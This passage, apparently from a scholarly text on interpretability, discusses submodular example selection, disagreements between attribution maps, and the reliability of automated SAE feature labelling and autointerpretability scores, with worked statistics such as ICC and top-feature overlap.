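The procedure adds inputs one at a time, always taking the one that raises c(V) the most. A feature counts only once, so a second input with the same explanation adds nothing. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, guarantees that the procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

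Suppose a spam filter has blocked 100 messages, each because of one word with a weight of 1. The word was "prize" in 60 messages, "invoice" in 30, "password" in nine, and an employee's surname in one. The words' importances are about 7.7, 5.5, 3 and 1. With B = 4, submodular pick shows one message of each kind. Four random messages would include the surname message only 4% of the time, and three random messages would all be about prizes 21% of the time. But a random sample would show that "prize" is the usual reason, while the four picked messages make every reason look equally common.

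Hand-picking examples works best when the presenter already suspects a cue. To check whether a classifier relies on a hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the tag and computing the attribution map for the class the tag might indicate. Submodular pick can find cues that nobody suspected, but only if the explanations give them weight, and it will also find cues that the explanations highlight by mistake. It is harder to apply to photographs than to text, where the same word can be matched across messages, because someone has to decide whether regions in two photographs show the same thing.

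### Different maps for different questions

Defenders of having many methods can argue that the maps often only seem to disagree, because they measure different things. A gradient map shows what a small change would do, integrated gradients divide the difference from a baseline among the pixels, and occlusion shows what would happen if a region were missing. In the example with two white patches, all the methods gave correct results.

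The disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found on the defendants' data give this defence some support. Gradient and SmoothGrad explanations consistently agreed, as did integrated gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. Suppose a defendant's age is one unit below average, so x = −1, and the gradient is +2. The gradient correctly shows that a higher age would raise the score. If the model is roughly linear, the product, −2, also correctly shows that this defendant's age lowers the score compared with an average age.

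The defence holds if the presenter states the question first and words the conclusion as an answer to it. An occlusion map can support the claim "Covering the ears with grey lowers the score by half", and a reader can check it, but "The network looks at the ears" is too vague for any of these methods to settle. The defence doesn't apply when two maps used for the same question differ, as when SmoothGrad maps change from run to run because the presenter averaged too few noisy copies. It also doesn't help someone who picked a map because it matched their intuition, since they had no question in mind that the other maps failed to answer.

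## Whether automated explanation removes human selection

A researcher who keeps whichever attribution map fits their intuition gives others no rule for repeating the choice. Automated labelling of SAE features seems to remove the researcher from this process. A program collects texts that activate a feature, one language model labels the feature, and another tests the label, with the same instructions for every feature. Researchers use this procedure to produce autointerpretability scores.

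### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced automated explanation for neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A second model receives a series of tokens with the neuron's activation on each one and writes a short account of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the explanations, then had it predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, but described the explanations as imperfect when it announced the work.

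Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs with far more features than GPT-2 has neurons. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Run the network on 10 million tokens of web text and record every feature's activations.
2. For each feature, choose some 32-token excerpts that activate it, mark the activating tokens and list their strengths.
3. Show the excerpts to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short label.
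4. Choose 100 excerpts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength, and 100 that don't.
5. Give another model, the scorer, the label and these excerpts, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
6. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The scorer can answer several kinds of question, and each kind gives a different score.

| Score | What the scorer does | What the number means |
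|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly each token activates the feature | Correlation between predicted and real activations, where 0 is chance |
| Detection | Picks out the excerpts that activate the feature | How well it separates active from inactive excerpts, where 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | How well it separates correct from incorrect marks, where 0.5 is chance |
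| Purity | Rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the label | Whether the excerpts that fit the label have the highest activations |

Suppose a feature activates on the word "the", but only in passages about bridges. The label "passages about bridges" would do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because the scorer would expect words like "span" to be marked rather than "the". Among 600 features scored by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores.

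To calculate purity, the program discards excerpts that express the label only partly and ranks the rest by activation. Let P be the number that clearly fit the label, and let c_r be 1 if the excerpt at rank r fits and 0 if it doesn't. Purity is the average precision,

$$\text{AP}=\frac1P\sum_r c_r\,\frac{c_1+\dots+c_r}{r}$$

If the first and third of four excerpts fit, this is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the third and fourth fit, it falls to (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.42.

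### The case for a single rule

At its best, automation would label every feature by the same published procedure. A dull feature would get the same prompt and number of excerpts as a striking one, and readers could recognise a bad label by its low score. They would not need to trust a researcher's account of what features are usually like, because they could look up every feature's score or rerun the program. This resembles the mechanical objectivity that nineteenth-century atlas makers sought by using cameras.

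The labels seem good enough to make this a serious proposal. On more than 500 features, mostly from Google's model Gemma 2 9B, labels written by Llama 3.1 70B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and a median detection score of 0.74. Labels written by a person scored 0.75 and 0.74. Random labels scored 0.51 on both, so the scores depend on the label's content.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to the original labels, which GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and found worse results. It checked whether each neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Even the labels that GPT-4 had rated most confidently had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little of the effect that the labels implied. SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, so their labels may do better, but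 showing this would require the same kind of test.

### Which excerpts the explainer sees

Step 2 of the pipeline requires choosing which examples to show, as any display of examples does. Paulo and colleagues tried three rules for making this choice and tested the resulting labels on the whole range of activations. The last column gives another score, embedding, for which a small model measures how closely the label and each excerpt match in meaning.

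| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| A random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| A fixed number from each band of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

These medians differ only slightly, and the strongest excerpts rank first instead of last on the embedding score, but the choice of excerpts can matter a great deal for a single feature. For one feature, the explainer's label from the strongest excerpts covered the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Its label from random excerpts also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest excerpts led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while random excerpts led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

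Neither rule is best for every feature, and a researcher can't discover this by testing labels only on the strongest excerpts. Paulo and colleagues point out that such a test would have hidden the advantage of the broader samples.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues, who found that automated measures often fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones, used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

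- the trained network
- a network whose weights were all random, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network
- the network as it stood before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained network received a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation

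They trained a separate SAE for each version at every layer they tested, using 100 million tokens. They then scored 100 random features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

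Paulo and colleagues randomised the SAE rather than the network, and its features scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. This is compatible with the result from Heap and colleagues, who trained an SAE on a randomised network. Together, the results suggest that fuzzing scores can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but often can't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

A likely reason is that a random network preserves enough of the text's own structure for an SAE to find. To check, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

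$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features probably detected only one or a few tokens.

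Fuzzing and detection are poor at distinguishing such features from more sophisticated ones. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random inactive excerpt rarely contains the word that activates the feature. A scorer given the label "the word 'span'" would therefore do almost as well on a feature that responds to "span" only in passages about bridges as on one that responds to it everywhere. Inactive excerpts containing the same word would separate the two, but the usual test includes very few of them.

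One reply to the finding of Heap and colleagues is that other comparisons did separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in a one-layer language model, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. The language-model result agrees with the gap in the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues answer the chess result by saying that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the way that words are, so an SAE has less to find in the input.

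The other reply, which Heap and colleagues raise themselves, is that passing on the structure of the input is a simple computation, and the SAE may describe that computation faithfully. This defends the SAE, but not the usual reading of a high average score, which is that the features reflect something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a randomised network alongside the real one.

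### The same features, scored again

A score that depended only on the feature would come out much the same if the program used different excerpts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They calculated all four scores for up to 267 features per experiment and changed one setting at a time:

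- the corpus (the Pile, which is a broad mixture of texts, C4, which is web text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which ten excerpts the program picked at random from a feature's 100 strongest (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. To measure reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For n features with k scores each, let s_ij be feature i's score on draw j, s̄_i its average, and s̄ the average of all the scores. Then

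$$\text{ICC}=\frac{M_B-M_W}{M_B+(k-1)M_W},\qquad M_B=\frac{k}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar s_i-\bar s)^2,\qquad M_W=\frac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)^2$$

where M_B measures the variation between features and M_W the variation within them. The paper prints the simulation scores of two Pythia features on all five draws.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
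| 2208 | 0.251 | 0.729 | 0.498 | −0.008 | −0.177 | 0.259 |
| 13746 | −0.316 | 0.401 | 0.707 | 0.451 | −0.155 | 0.218 |

Each average lies 0.0205 from the overall average of 0.238, so M_B is 5 × 2 × 0.0205², or 0.0042. For the two features, the squared distances of the scores from their feature's average add up to 0.539 and 0.751, so M_W is 1.290/8, or 0.161. The ICC is therefore (0.0042 − 0.161)/(0.0042 + 4 × 0.161), which is about −0.24. A true share of variation can't be negative, but the estimate can be when the features' averages are closer together than expected from the scatter in their scores.

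The researchers chose these features to illustrate instability, so the result is lower than for features in general. The next table covers all the features they scored. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus. The researchers consider an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of 0.75 or above good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
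| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores were reliable when only the wording of the label changed. They were much less reliable when the excerpts changed, which is a problem because there is no reason to prefer one random draw to another. Changes in the label explain little of this variation. Feature 2208 got nearly the same label about algebraic equations on every draw, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so comparing labels from different runs would not have revealed the problem.

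### The ten best features

Researchers often use scores to find good features to study or display, so the researchers also checked whether the same features came out on top each time. If two lists of ten share one feature, they contain 19 different features between them, and their Jaccard overlap is 1/19, or 0.053. With k features on each list and N in the pool, the overlap expected by chance is roughly

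$$\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

For the 159 Apertus features in the draw experiment, that is 10/308, or 0.032. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "lift" of 1.6. Chance would give a lift of 1, and identical lists would give about 31.

The average lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. The Apertus figure would result if six of the ten possible pairs of draws shared a single feature and the other four shared none. The lift for detection was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, and for purity 1.7 and 2.2. Only fuzzing was clearly above chance, at 6.2 and 4.5, and even its lists had mostly different features. Another run of the same program would usually produce a different ten highest-scoring features, even though a paper that printed its top ten would look free of favouritism.

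### How much of the instability comes from this study's settings

Some of the unreliability probably comes from the small number of test excerpts. For detection, the researchers used 20, ten that activated the feature and ten that did not, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 200. If a scorer is right 75% of the time, its score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 20 excerpts and 3 with 200. With only 20 yes-or-no answers, detection scores also change in steps of 0.05. Many features must therefore have tied, and the choice of the ten best may have depended partly on how the program broke the ties.

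Simulation scores may be even noisier. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. With 20 texts, even worthless predictions would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Within a single draw, simulation scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35 across features, so noise could account for much of the difference between features. Fuzzing averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance and far below the median of 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues reported. Its poor reliability may therefore reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general.

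The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. If the program had drawn excerpts independently for each feature, errors in more than 200 features would mostly have cancelled, and the average would have varied by only about 0.02 from draw to draw. The averages on Apertus ranged almost as widely, and the five draws came in the same order on both models, so something must have moved the scores of all the features together. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every feature and so picked the same places from each ranked pool.

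Such shared shifts lower the ICC without changing the ranking of features. Removing them, as far as the published averages allow, raises the ICC for simulation to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The rankings themselves were therefore unstable, as the overlaps also show.

### Settings against architectures

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE, because researchers commonly use these scores to argue that one type is better than another. For every score on both models, the four settings together accounted for more variation than the type of SAE. In the paper's table, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia, and the type of SAE accounts for 2%. The paper's text gives 59% and "less than 7%", but the conclusion is the same.

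This comparison is a strong reason not to compare scores across papers, which usually differ in corpus and sampling. It is weaker evidence that the type of SAE hardly matters, because it sets the sum of four sources of variation against one, and testing two SAEs on the same corpus removes the largest of the four for detection. The paper describes all the differences between types on Apertus as small, but its averages imply that two types differ on detection by about 0.7 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a medium or large effect.

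A feature may do one job in prose and another in code, which may explain some of the differences between corpora. It can't explain all of them, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The explainer also gave one Apertus feature a different label on each corpus. It chose "headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, physical descriptions on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. Every label got a respectable simulation score, between 0.68 and 0.82, so readers who saw only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

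### A check and a checklist

The researchers propose a Stability Check to run before anyone interprets a difference in scores:

1. Choose one setting to vary, by default the random draw, and keep the others fixed.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times on the same features.
3. Calculate the ICC. If it is below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable and try to replicate them under other conditions.
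4. Calculate the lift for the top features on each pair of runs. If it is below 2, treat the choice of top features as close to chance.

They call passing both tests a minimum condition, and the second is very easy to pass. When each run lists ten of 159 features, a lift of 2 means two runs share just over one feature on average. That may be enough to show the ranking isn't pure noise, but studying the ten best features requires far more agreement.

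Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items.

| Item | What to report | What the study itself used for the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, size and kind of text | The Pile, 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens |
| Sampling | How many activating examples, and how the program selected them | Ten, at random from the 100 strongest |
| Draws | The number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | Five |
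| Explainer | The model's name and version | Gemini Flash |
| Stability | The ICC, the lift or both | Both |

The list doesn't include the scorer, probably because the study used only one. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, replacing the 70-billion-parameter scorer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.69. Stronger scorers may agree more closely with each other. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Researchers should also state how they chose the inactive excerpts and which features they excluded, since both can change the result.

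The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested one layer of each model, did not test every combination of settings, and don't claim that their results hold for all scorers, layers or types of SAE. They also measured only whether the scores are consistent. A pipeline could give each feature a wrong label, repeat that label and its score on every run, and still pass both tests if the scores differed enough between features.

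### Choices that move into the settings

Automation almost completely removes one kind of selection, because nobody can skip a feature that looks too messy to label once the program is running. But people still choose beforehand which features and excerpts the program will use, and these choices vary a good deal. *ScopeSAE* (2026) and *DLM-Scope* (2026), which both apply SAEs to language models, use quite different selection rules from C²R and from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

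| Work | Features scored | Excerpts for the label | Excerpts for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ScopeSAE* | 100 at random, after two filters | The strongest | None; the same model writes the label and gives the score |
| *DLM-Scope* | Up to 1,000, each with at least 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens | High-activation excerpts | Strong, weaker and inactive ones |
| *C²R* | 128 | 15 | 15 new ones |
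| *Massive Activations* | The 100 most damaging to remove, and 100 random active ones | Up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the range | Up to 50 active and 50 inactive, plus up to 50 inactive ones on which a similar feature fires |

*ScopeSAE* calls the features that pass its filters "interpretable features" before GPT-4o has scored any of them. The 100 features it scores are a random sample of those that passed, but a reader could easily mistake their average score for that of the whole SAE. A minimum activation count sounds more neutral, but it can also exclude many features. On the web text that Paulo and colleagues used, 30% of the features in one large SAE activated no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 15% on the Pile. A rule requiring more than 200 activations would therefore exclude twice as many features on the web text as on the Pile.

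The choice of score also affects which features look uninterpretable. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. It scored 0.6 on detection. They therefore developed intervention scoring, in which the scorer reads text that the model wrote while the researchers raised the feature's activation. Many features that scored badly on the usual tests did well on this one.

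Settings like these are easier to check than a researcher's taste, if the paper states them, because someone else can change one and run the program again. Van der Ben and colleagues did this with about 46,000 calls to language models. A comparable study of people would be very hard to run. Jermyn, for example, could not have scored the same features five times without remembering his earlier answers. Researchers can still try several settings and report only the one with the most flattering results, but fixing the settings in advance would guard against that.

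Automation also makes it possible to explain many more features, though this gain shrinks as the explanations get more thorough. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own tests of a feature. Its descriptions of what activates a feature scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for an earlier agent, but the comparison covered only 100 features. The researchers limited two further configurations, which used the coding agent Claude Code, to 25 features because of the cost.

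Cheap pipelines can use some of their spare capacity to repeat the measurement. If one draw has a reliability of ρ, the average of m independent draws has a reliability of

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For detection on Pythia, where ρ was 0.18, averaging five draws would raise it to about 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. On Apertus, where ρ was 0.07, passing 0.5 would take 14 draws. If ρ is zero, as the estimates for simulation and purity suggest, averaging more draws of the same kind won't help, and the researcher needs a better test.
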